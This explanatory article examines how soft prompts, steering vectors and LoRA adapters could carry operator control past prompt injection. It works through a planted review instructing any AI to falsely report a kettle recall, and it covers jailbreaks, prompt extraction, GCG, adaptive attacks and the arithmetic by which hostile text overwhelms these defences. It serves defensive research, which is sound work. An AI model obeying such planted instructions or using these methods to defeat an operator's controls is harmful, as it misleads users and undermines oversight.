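# Soft prompts, steering vectors and adapters as channels for controlling language models

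## Prompts, injected instructions and three ways to condition a model without text

Soft prompts, steering vectors and adapters are three ways to change what a language model does without giving it an instruction in words. Each consists of numbers: extra vectors in the model's input, a vector added to its internal state, or a small set of extra weights. Researchers developed the common forms between 2021 and 2023, mostly to make large models cheaper to customise. Security researchers have since taken them up because a model normally receives both the operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, so an attacker who can get text in front of the model can try to pass it off as an instruction. An instruction given as a vector might avoid this weakness, since a web page or an email can contain only text.

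### How a language model processes text

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or "sub-word" units (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking it up in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as keeping a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The total starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes the total as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream is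 a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Vectors like this, which the model computes on the way from input to output, are called its activations.

Attention moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, an attention head compares stream i with the stream at each position j up to and including i, and computes a weight A<sub>ij</sub> from each comparison. It then adds the sum Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>Mx<sub>j</sub> to stream i, where x<sub>j</sub> is the stream at position j and M is a matrix fixed in training. This is how the word "it" can pick up information about the noun it stands for. No term in the sum represents who wrote the token at position j, so authorship can affect the result only if the vectors encode it.

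### One stream of tokens

A shop runs a summariser for product reviews. In the system prompt, the operator's text instructions that come before the user's messages, the shop tells the model to summarise reviews briefly and fairly. A customer asks what buyers think of a kettle. The software fetches the product page, which has forty reviews, one of them written by a competitor. That review has two sentences about a leaking lid, then a third instructing any AI that processes the page to report that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle.

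The shop, the customer and the competitor wrote those words, and the software joins them end to end into one sequence. Even a plain chatbot works this way. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows a user's one-line question inside a longer prompt, with system text before it and scaffolding around it. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) writes the model's response as f(s ⊕ x), where s is the instruction, x is the data and ⊕ joins two strings. The competitor replaces x with a doctored version x̃, and the model computes f(s ⊕ x̃) by the same steps.

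Databases had a similar problem in the 1990s, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and have no built-in separation between instructions and data.

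The obvious remedy is to label the parts, and chat models have special marker tokens that show where the system text, the user's turn and the output of a tool such as a web browser each begin. Developers also train their models to give the parts different authority. The provider controls the markers, which is an advantage over ordinary punctuation. But a marker is still a token with an embedding, and it affects the rest of the text through attention, as any word does, so a model respects it only as far as training has taught it to.

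Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured that force. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's activations alone. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found that style outweighed the markers. The parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's words.

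A classifier's output is indirect evidence, but the attack results support the same conclusion. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) leak private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. Markers and training still have some use. In a related test, most models fell for a plain injected command no more than 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute such results to training on familiar attacks, which would leave the models exposed to unfamiliar ones. This is compatible with David C's advice that marking off the data makes injection harder and that operators should distrust any product that promises to stop it.

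### Three kinds of attack

The competitor in the kettle example is attempting a prompt injection. Liu and colleagues define this as altering the data so that the application performs the attacker's task (the injected task) instead of the user's (the target task). The shop and the customer are both honest, and the customer is the likely victim. A false summary is a mild outcome, but an injected task can do direct damage when the model can also send email or change files. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on attacks against agents now concerns instructions hidden in outside material of this kind.

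In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer or operator has forbidden, such as help with a weapon. A developer can train a model to ignore every command inside a retrieved web page, because web pages aren't supposed to give the model commands. But the model is meant to carry out the user's commands, so a defence against jailbreaks has to separate acceptable requests from forbidden ones. Labelling the source of the text can't do this, because both kinds of request come from the user.

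In prompt extraction, an attacker, usually a user, tries to get the model to reveal its hidden system prompt, which an operator may regard as a trade secret. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts an early case in which Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its instructions with a short typed request. IBM and many researchers count this as prompt injection. It has a separate name here because it needs different defences. Preventing a model from following instructions in a web page does not prevent it from revealing its system prompt to a user.

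### Three channels that carry no text

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that sits among the token embeddings and matches no words in the vocabulary. If x is the matrix of embeddings for the ordinary text, with one row per token, and t is a matrix with a few rows of the same width, the model receives

[t; x]

which is t stacked on top of x. The notation comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, who trained such vectors as a defence. The idea is older. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, started from random vectors or from the embeddings of real words, then adjusted them step by step to make the correct answers to a set of training examples more probable. The model's own weights stayed frozen. On a model with 11 billion parameters, their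 prompts matched the quality of retraining every weight, with over 20,000 times fewer numbers to store per task. Smaller models showed a gap.

A few months earlier, Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had trained vectors for every layer, not only for the input. They point out that a continuous prompt can express more than a written one, because written text can only use the embeddings of real tokens. They also suggest training a separate prefix for each user on that user's data alone, so that data from different users does not mix. This is a kind of argument for separation, but it concerns training data rather than hostile input.

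A steering vector goes into the residual stream while the model runs. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering factor, sets its strength and sign. A positive α strengthens the behaviour that v represents and a negative one weakens it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained v by subtraction, a method they call activation addition. They ran the model once on a prompt such as "Love" and once on its opposite, "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer both times, and took the difference. The method needs no training and as few as two prompts. With a vector for weddings in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings at the best layer, against about 2% without it. (Turner and colleagues credit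 the term "steering vector" to 2022 work by Subramani and others, who searched for such vectors by optimisation.)

Control of this kind can be crude. Beckmann and Queloz describe an Anthropic experiment with a closely related technique, in which researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Gentler settings have drawbacks too. When Turner and colleagues steered a model called OPT away from toxic language, the toxicity score of its output fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

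Adapters change the weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA freezes W and uses

W + αBA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W but far fewer free numbers behind it. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full retraining would adjust about 151 million numbers; with B and A only four columns and four rows deep, LoRA adjusts 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add the product into W permanently, at no cost in speed, or keep it separate and swap adapters between tasks.

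Hu and colleagues use "adapter" for an older method that inserts whole new layers, but later writing often applies the word to LoRA as well. The scaling number in Hu and colleagues' formula is α divided by the rank (the four in the example above). *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this ratio with a single factor, also called α, which can be raised, lowered or made negative in the same way for LoRA and steering vectors.

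All this early work was meant to make customisation efficient and to control a model's topic or tone. The methods also have a property that matters for security, though it was incidental to those aims. Text enters a model through the embedding table, so text in a hostile review cannot be used to place an arbitrary vector in the input, add one at layer 16 or edit a weight matrix. Only the trusted party can therefore write to the channel. This is a weaker guarantee than non-interference, which would prevent hostile text from changing the effect of what the trusted party wrote.

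### How researchers measure attacks

Most of the evidence on these channels is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker asked. A lower ASR is safer. Benchmarks define success differently, so an ASR of 5% may describe quite different levels of safety on two benchmarks. On one set of 208 samples, Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response begins with a word specified in the injected text. On other benchmarks, they use a second language model to judge whether the response carries out the injected instruction.

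The figure also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. Many evaluations replay a fixed list of known attacks, which shows little about how a defence would hold up against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) mounted adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and exceeded a 90% success rate against the majority, although most of the 12 had originally reported rates near zero. One of them, Spotlighting, marks off trusted text with special delimiters. A benchmark's stock attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. These figures date from October 2025 and cover defences of that period, but a low ASR still means little unless the defence has been tested with adaptive attacks.

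Gradient-based attacks are a narrower category, in which an attacker who has the model's weights uses gradients to search for text that produces a chosen response. A gradient measures how a small change in each input number would alter the output. The common example is GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It made the open model Vicuna produce an exact target phrase in 88 of 100 cases. Text optimised on open models also worked on closed ones, succeeding up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time against Claude. Researchers still use GCG as a standard test.

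Surviving a gradient attack such as GCG is limited evidence that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. They also found skilled human attackers highly effective. GCG is adaptive only if the attacker tailors it to the defence, and many papers use even weaker tests than an off-the-shelf run. Wang and colleagues counted 14 papers out of 37 whose attacks rely on automated search, but found that defences are still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

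ASR measures only whether hostile text can defeat a channel made of vectors or weights. An operator also needs to know whether people can check what was sent through the channel. Anyone who speaks the language can read a system prompt and object to a line in it. A soft prompt of five vectors for the 11-billion-parameter model that Lester and colleagues used is a list of 20,480 numbers, and people can't tell from reading them whether they make the model polite or make it subtly favor one brand of kettle.

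## What separation means and how hostile text can still interfere

### Exclusive write access and non-interference

Let f(c, u) be a model's output, where c is whatever the trusted operator has put into the channel and u is text that an attacker may have written. The channel has exclusive write access if c stays the same for every u. Soft prompts, steering vectors and adapters all meet this condition as long as nobody tampers with their files. Non-interference is a condition on f. If the operator chose c to produce some behaviour, the model must show that behaviour for every u.

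Exclusive write access to the control signal does not guarantee non-interference, because the model's output depends on both that signal and the text. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes a working system with this gap. An overlay is a trained edit to the residual stream that the serving software applies to a chosen stretch of text, for example to mark a web page as a source whose instructions the model must not follow. Text cannot create or remove a mark, but it does influence internal states that affect the model's response to the mark.

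Non-interference comes from computer security, where it usually concerns secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets out a version in which two runs that differ only in their secrets must look identical to an observer. With injected instructions, the worry is that untrusted input will affect what trusted input was meant to control. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents by dividing their input into trusted instructions and untrusted observations.

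Taken literally, the condition is too strict for almost any useful system. A summary of forty reviews, for example, has to depend on the reviews. Dongol instead compares an agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. A disclosure counts as a leak only if the reference agent would not have made it. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected command makes the assistant send the calendar, that is not a leak, because the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting. If the command makes the assistant include a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would not have sent the code. A similar comparison suits an instruction held in a vector. The competitor's review may change the content of the summary, as any review may, but it should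 not change whether the model follows the shop's instruction to be fair.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, drew the line elsewhere. Their condition covers decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. These may depend on what the untrusted text means but not on how the attacker encodes it, so a model must treat a request and the same request in base64 alike. Pant and colleagues then proved that no mechanism working only inside the model's shared computation can guarantee even this. Their proof combines three facts:

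- Even the best classifier for telling trusted states from untrusted ones has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), where TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The error is zero only if they never overlap.
- Attention carries untrusted content into the states from which the model computes its decisions.
- Training covers finitely many of the endless ways to encode a message.

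A vector from the operator changes the numbers that enter this computation, but the decision still happens inside it, so the theorem appears to cover all three channels. However, the theorem only rules out a guarantee and doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeed. For states deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. The competitor could leave out the command and write that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle. That review contains no instruction, yet a summariser that works correctly may repeat the claim. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built attacks that misrepresent the situation in this way. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate,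 and that a defender who tightens the rules will block legitimate flows.

### Who can write to each channel

Most customers of commercial models cannot write to any of these channels. Through a standard chat interface, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Just Ask*, an outsider can send text and read text, with no access to weights, attention patterns or other internal states. They were describing an attacker's position, but an operator who rents a model over the same kind of interface is not much better off, because the system prompt is also text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, designed a defence for models that may run on somebody else's servers and tuned only its written prompts. Training a soft prompt takes gradients, which are generally not available for such models. Some researchers have called on hosts to accept prefixes in place of written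 prompts, according to Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

Whoever runs the model controls access to the channel. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can train a soft prompt, add a steering vector or attach an adapter. A company that rents a model has to ask the host to do this and then trust the host. It already relies on that trust, since the host can change the weights or the prompt without the company noticing.

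Users can't edit the words of a written system prompt either, but an attacker can write the same words further down. This doesn't work against a soft prompt because no text can reproduce it, so the attacker has to interfere with its effect instead.

### Soft prompts compete for attention

An attention head at a late position in the input, where the model is about to produce its next token, compares a query from that position with a key from every position it can attend to. Each comparison gives a score s<sub>j</sub>. The softmax turns each score into a weight by dividing e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> by the sum of all such terms, so the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

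Now split the sum into a part for the trained prefix and a part for the text. Let Z<sub>P</sub> be the total of e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> over the prefix and Z<sub>T</sub> the total over the text. Then

output = λ·o<sub>P</sub> + (1 − λ)·o<sub>T</sub>, with λ = Z<sub>P</sub> / (Z<sub>P</sub> + Z<sub>T</sub>)

Here o<sub>P</sub> is what the head would output if it attended only to the prefix, o<sub>T</sub> is what it would output from the text alone, and λ is the prefix's share of the softmax. He, Zhou and colleagues derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) to show that prefix-tuning works much like an adapter, in that it blends a learned term into the head's ordinary output.

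Attention in these models is causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Vectors at the start of the input therefore attend only to one another, and the text that follows does not affect their keys and values at any layer. Petrov and colleagues note that if the operator put a soft prompt after the text, its deeper states would depend on that text. Prefix-tuning avoids this dependence in either position because it sets the trained states at every layer directly.

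Fixing the prefix's keys and values does not fix λ, however, because the denominator of λ includes Z<sub>T</sub>. Suppose five prefix vectors each score 4 and 500 text tokens each score 0. Since e<sup>4</sup> is about 54.6, Z<sub>P</sub> is 273 and Z<sub>T</sub> is 500, so λ is 273/773, or about 0.35. The prefix is about 1% of the input but gets over a third of the attention. An attacker then leaves the prefix unchanged and rewrites 20 of the text tokens so they each score 5. Since e<sup>5</sup> is about 148.4, Z<sub>T</sub> rises to 480 + 2,968 = 3,448, and λ drops to 273/3,721, or about 0.07. The 20 hostile tokens now get about 80% of the attention.

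Long text also lowers λ, even without clever wording. With 5,000 text tokens at score 0, λ is about 0.05. Hostile text can also change the prefix's own scores, because each score measures the match between a fixed key and a query from a later position, and the text helps to form that query. If hostile text of the original length shifts the query so that the prefix vectors score 2 instead of 4, λ falls to 0.07 with every text token still at 0.

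Dilution is a problem even without an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame it for the poor results of prefix-tuning on modern models, which often work on long inputs. They took the learned term out of the softmax and added it separately, so a longer input no longer shrinks it. The head now outputs o<sub>T</sub> + φ(q)M, where M is a trained matrix and φ(q) is a function of the query q. They made the change to improve accuracy, not security, and hostile text can still affect the learned term through the query.

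### What a prefix can make a model ignore

Within one attention layer, an operator cannot use a prefix to make the model pay less attention to commands in the data relative to the rest of the text. The ratio between the weights of two text tokens is e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>/e<sup>s<sub>k</sub></sup>, which does not depend on the prefix. Petrov and colleagues write the new weight of each text token as its old weight times 1 − λ, where λ is the prefix's share of the attention. In the example above, each hostile token gets 148 times the attention of a neutral one, and no prefix in that layer can change this figure. A prefix can only take a share of the attention and add its own values to the output. If it has a single vector, that addition always points in the same direction.

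Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task gave 0%. Prefixes did much better at calling up skills the model already had. When a model had learned four tasks and had no way to tell which to perform, a one-vector prefix selected the right task with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine existing skills. In a 40-layer model, it reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one to each number, but 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.

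If these results hold for large models, a soft prompt can defend a model only by using an ability the model already has, such as treating a passage as material to discuss. Petrov and colleagues caution that they mostly studied toy problems.

The limit on attention is looser in deeper layers. At position i, the first layer's output is λ<sub>i</sub>μ + (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>)t<sub>i</sub>, where t<sub>i</sub> is what the layer would have produced without the prefix, μ is the constant vector that the prefix contributes and λ<sub>i</sub> is the prefix's share at that position. The second layer computes its scores by multiplying pairs of these outputs. Expanding the product gives the original score, scaled down, plus three terms that contain μ. One of these terms multiplies μ with t<sub>j</sub>, the content of the token that the head is reading. This term lets a prefix raise or lower a token's score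 depending on the token's content, so a prefix could in principle make the second layer attend less to tokens that look like commands.

This derivation leaves out several parts of a real transformer, including the feed-forward layers and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found experimentally that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in full-size models. Petrov and colleagues still expect prefixes to be less expressive than retraining, because each new term depends on the content of only one of the two tokens it compares. Hostile text can interfere through the same route as the prefix, since hostile text affects the shares λ<sub>i</sub> and the content t<sub>j</sub>.

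### Steering vectors are added to whatever the text produces

The software adds a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the residual stream at full strength whether the input has five tokens or 5,000, because the vector doesn't compete with those tokens in a softmax. But the later layers receive the sum h + αv, and the text determines h, the activation before the addition.

Suppose that the later layers compute a single number, w·h, and that the model keeps to the operator's rule when this number is positive. With steering, the number becomes

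w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Suppose the second term, the vector's contribution, is 3. An ordinary review gives w·h = −1, so the total is 2 and the model follows the rule. A hostile review gives w·h = −4, so the total is −1 and the model breaks the rule. The hostile review can't change the vector's contribution, but it can still change the outcome, which is what the operator cares about.

The operator could double the steering factor to raise the hostile total to 2, but an attacker who could push w·h down to −7 would succeed again, and even modest steering makes text less natural. Ordinary words can move activations along such directions, since Turner and colleagues derived their vectors from short written prompts.

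One alternative to adding a constant is to remove whatever the text has put there. Wu and colleagues use such an operation when they train vectors to suppress a concept. If d is the direction of the unwanted behaviour, the software replaces h with

h − (max(0, h·d) / ‖d‖²)·d

This operation subtracts the whole component along d if it is positive and otherwise does nothing. Suppose an ordinary review puts 1 unit along d and a hostile one puts 4. Adding a constant −3 leaves −2 and 1, so the hostile review still has a positive component. Removing the component leaves 0 in both cases. The operation therefore achieves non-interference, but only along d and at that layer. The text may carry the same information along other directions, and a later layer may then restore the behaviour.

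Penman makes the edit depend much more on the input by using a small trained network to compute a correction from h. Without that dependence, the edit would be one constant vector per layer. A correction computed from h can adapt to hostile text, unlike a constant vector, but hostile text can also change the correction.

### Adapters respond to their input

A layer adapted with LoRA outputs Wx + αBAx, so the adapter's change to the output, αBAx, depends on the input x and is zero wherever Ax = 0. For a two-dimensional example, let α = 1, let A be the row (1, 0) and let B be the column (0, 2). The adapter then adds twice the first coordinate of x to the second coordinate of the output. Suppose that a higher second coordinate in the output makes the model more likely to follow the operator's rule.

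| Input x | Ax | Change BAx |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | (0, −2) |

For the first input, the adapter works as the operator intended. For the second, it has no effect, although its weights are still in place and unchanged. For the third, it pushes the model away from the rule. A steering vector can't reverse like this, since it adds the same amount to every input.

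A large model has far more room for such inputs. A rank-four adapter on a matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, responds to only four directions in its input, so x can vary in at least 12,284 dimensions without changing the adapter's contribution. This is useful for customisation, because an adapter for legal documents can leave the model's handling of recipes unchanged. But it also makes security depend on training the adapter to respond to hostile text as well as to ordinary text. Operators usually attach LoRA to many matrices across many layers, so text that stops one adapter from contributing may leave the others active.

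Adapters are also a more powerful tool for the operator than a prefix. They can alter the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so change the relative attention among text tokens within a single layer. Even without changing those matrices, they can teach a model skills that a prefix can't. Petrov and colleagues got 92% accuracy on the counting task by training a rank-one LoRA on the feed-forward layers of a four-layer model, compared with 0% for a prefix with the same number of trained values.

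### What an attacker can reach

These examples each follow a single head, readout or matrix through one or two layers, and their scores and activations are invented. A real attacker can't set those numbers freely, because the attacker chooses only the tokens and the trained weights determine the resulting states. Perhaps no review of reasonable length pushes the readout to −4, or the operator may have trained the vector against the texts that do.

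The operator can set internal states that text may never produce. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different completions. By adjusting one vector at the first position, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. But the operator has to fix a handful of vectors in advance, while the attacker may have thousands of tokens and can choose them after studying the defence.

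The arithmetic therefore shows that interference is possible, but only experiments can measure how often it succeeds. Penman, for example, found that GCG with access to the weights defeated the overlay on 72% of 50 test items, and on 14% after further training against such attacks.

### Separation outside the model

Another group of defences limits what hostile text can cause, even if it misleads a model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data, and writes a short Python program that an interpreter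 runs. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model without tool access reads it and returns a value, which the first model never sees. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before every tool call. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. A hostile review could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make the shop's agent send an email that wasn't already in the program. Pant and colleagues exclude such external controls from their impossibility theorem for this reason.

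*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails if the second model gains control over part of the plan, and that attacks on data within a valid plan need separate policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues broke the guarantee by connecting several protected agents. They asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database reached the third agent as part of its instructions from the first, and the third agent's planner added an email to an outside address. The attack worked because one agent's data became part of another's instructions, even though each agent kept the data it read out of its own trusted channel. They propose passing instructions and untrusted values between agents separately.

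CaMeL also lacks a proof that its data tracking is sound, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus*. For example, a program that changes a variable only when an account balance is low reveals a high balance by leaving the variable unchanged. CaMeL misses this leak because it labels only the assignments that run. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score.

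Even a proof of this kind does not make the model's written answers trustworthy. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted input cannot change which operation the system performs or authorise an outside action, but could only measure how well the written answers resisted injection. They resisted it 94% of the time on a held-out test and 87% of the time under adaptive attack. The kettle shop's model only produces written answers, so an external monitor has almost nothing to block, and the shop still depends on how well the model itself resists the competitor's review.

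## Learned token vectors in the input as a defence

Training a soft prompt can strengthen the model's own resistance without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues call their version DefensiveTokens. It consists of five vectors that the software places before everything else the model reads. They propose that the company that makes the model train the vectors once and publish them with it, so that each developer can decide whether to use them. A shop summarising reviews by strangers would use them, while someone polishing a private letter would leave them out and get exactly the original model.

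### Training the five vectors

Chen and colleagues began with Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of about 51,000 instructions, some of which come with a piece of data to work on. They ran the unmodified model on the examples and used its answers as the targets. They then injected a command, in one of two styles, into the data of half the examples and left the other half unchanged. The target for an attacked example was still the model's answer to the original version.

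They drew five vectors at random, each as wide as a token embedding, and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce the loss

L(t) = −log p(y | [t; x])

where x is the example, clean or attacked, y is the target answer and t holds the five vectors. The probability p is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of y in turn. If y has two tokens and the model gives them 0.5 and 0.4, then p is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If better vectors raise both to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.21.

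In the kettle example, the target is the summary the model wrote when the competitor's review contained only the complaint about the lid. The vectors can make that summary more probable only by getting the model to answer as if the command about the recall were missing. In the clean half of the data, the target is what the model would have written without the vectors, so vectors that disturb ordinary answers raise the loss, which limits side effects. Chen and colleagues consider it crucial to use the model's own answers, because this preserves the model's style.

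Training took one pass through the data, about an hour on four A100 GPUs. This takes roughly as much computation as fine-tuning the weights, since the gradients still have to pass through the whole model. The advantage over fine-tuning is that a developer can then switch the defence on or off by adding or omitting the learned vectors, which total about 20,000 numbers.

Lester and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each task. Here the instruction differs from one example to the next, so the vectors can't encode any particular task. What stays constant across the examples is which part of the input to obey. The shop therefore still writes "summarise briefly and fairly" in words, after the vectors, and only the policy of ignoring commands in the data takes vector form. (Putting the operator's own instructions into vectors is a separate idea, with different aims.)

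Even that policy relies on text markers. Chen and colleagues put the instruction in the system turn and the data in the user turn, using each model's existing markers, and the vectors give the model no other way to distinguish the two. In effect, the trained vectors make a frozen model give more weight to its own markers. The method also assumes an honest user, and Chen and colleagues state that it does not apply to jailbreaks or attempts to extract data.

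### Results against stock attacks and GCG

Chen and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On TaskTracker, the largest benchmark, with 31,000 samples, the average attack success rate fell from 27% to 0.24%, and no model exceeded 0.27%. On SEP, which has 9,100 samples with a different injected request in each, the average fell from about 80% to about 4%. It also fell from 27% to 5% on InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that call tools, even though its format is far from the training data. Qwen2.5, however, still followed 15.8% of the injections there.

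Written defences did much worse. One follows the instruction with a reminder not to obey commands in the data. On TaskTracker, this gave an average ASR of 27%, the same as no defence. The sandwich defence, which repeats the task after the data, lowered the average to 11%.

The vectors have little effect on the quality of answers in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues gave 805 instructions to models with and without the defence, and had a language model compare their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The defended models won 29.7% of the comparisons on average, and the undefended ones won 29.8%.

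The results are much worse for the defence under GCG, which searched for a suffix to add to the injected command. The table below gives ASRs in percent, and its last two rows are for LoRA adapters trained against injection. StruQ uses the same loss as the vectors, and SecAlign also penalises the answer that obeys the attacker.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
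|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| Written reminder | 96.6 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Sandwich | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Five trained vectors | 37.5 | 24.6 | 59.4 | 73.6 | 48.8 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.8 | 10.1 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 38.4 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 1.9 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 64.9 | 37.4 |

The comparison with StruQ best isolates the effect of the channel, because Chen and colleagues trained both defences on the same data with the same loss. The adapter is clearly stronger on the two Llama models, but the vectors do better on Falcon3. On Qwen2.5 the adapter is ahead by eight points, though both defences fail most of the time. The averages hide this variation between models, and nothing in these results explains it.

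A determined attacker could probably exceed the 48.8% average. Chen and colleagues call their test adaptive because the attacker knows the five vectors and computes gradients with them in place. This is stricter than replaying suffixes found on an undefended model, but the search used standard GCG, and Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that rely on such generic algorithms. The attacker needs the model's weights and the vectors, but anyone can download both if the model is open-weight and its maker publishes DefensiveTokens.

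### Whether text could imitate the vectors

For Llama 3.1, Chen and colleagues measured the size of each embedding by its 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of its 4,096 numbers. The embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary averaged 34, with a maximum of 47, while the trained vectors averaged 4,332. They infer from this gap that ordinary tokens could hardly provide a similar defence.

The finding supports a narrower claim, that text cannot reproduce these vectors. This would be just as true of a trained vector with a norm of 34, as long as it matched no row of the embedding table exactly. The norm provides very little evidence about whether some passage of text could have the same effect on the model.

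Most of the gap also existed before training. Chen and colleagues drew each starting number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average absolute value of such a number is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so an untrained vector of 4,096 numbers has a norm of about 3,270. Training increased the norm by only about a third.

A vector's size alone does not protect the model either. Chen and colleagues trained a single vector at a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of their usual setting. It started just as large as a vector trained at the usual rate, but the attack success rate on the 208-sample AlpacaFarm benchmark was 71.6%, compared with 69.2% for the undefended model. At the usual rate, one vector reduced it to 0.5%. Llama models also rescale each position's vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so an embedding a hundred times larger does not have a hundred times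 the influence.

Training does seem to work better when the vectors start large. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small vector first has to grow before the optimiser can reach a good solution. Five vectors that started from the embedding of a space ended with an attack success rate of 2.4%, compared with 0.5% from a random start. With 20 vectors, the attack success rate was 0% whether they started from random numbers, spaces or a written sentence, but the win rate was 29.0% from random numbers and just under 26% from the other two. For ordinary tasks, Lester and colleagues had instead found that starting from real words worked best.

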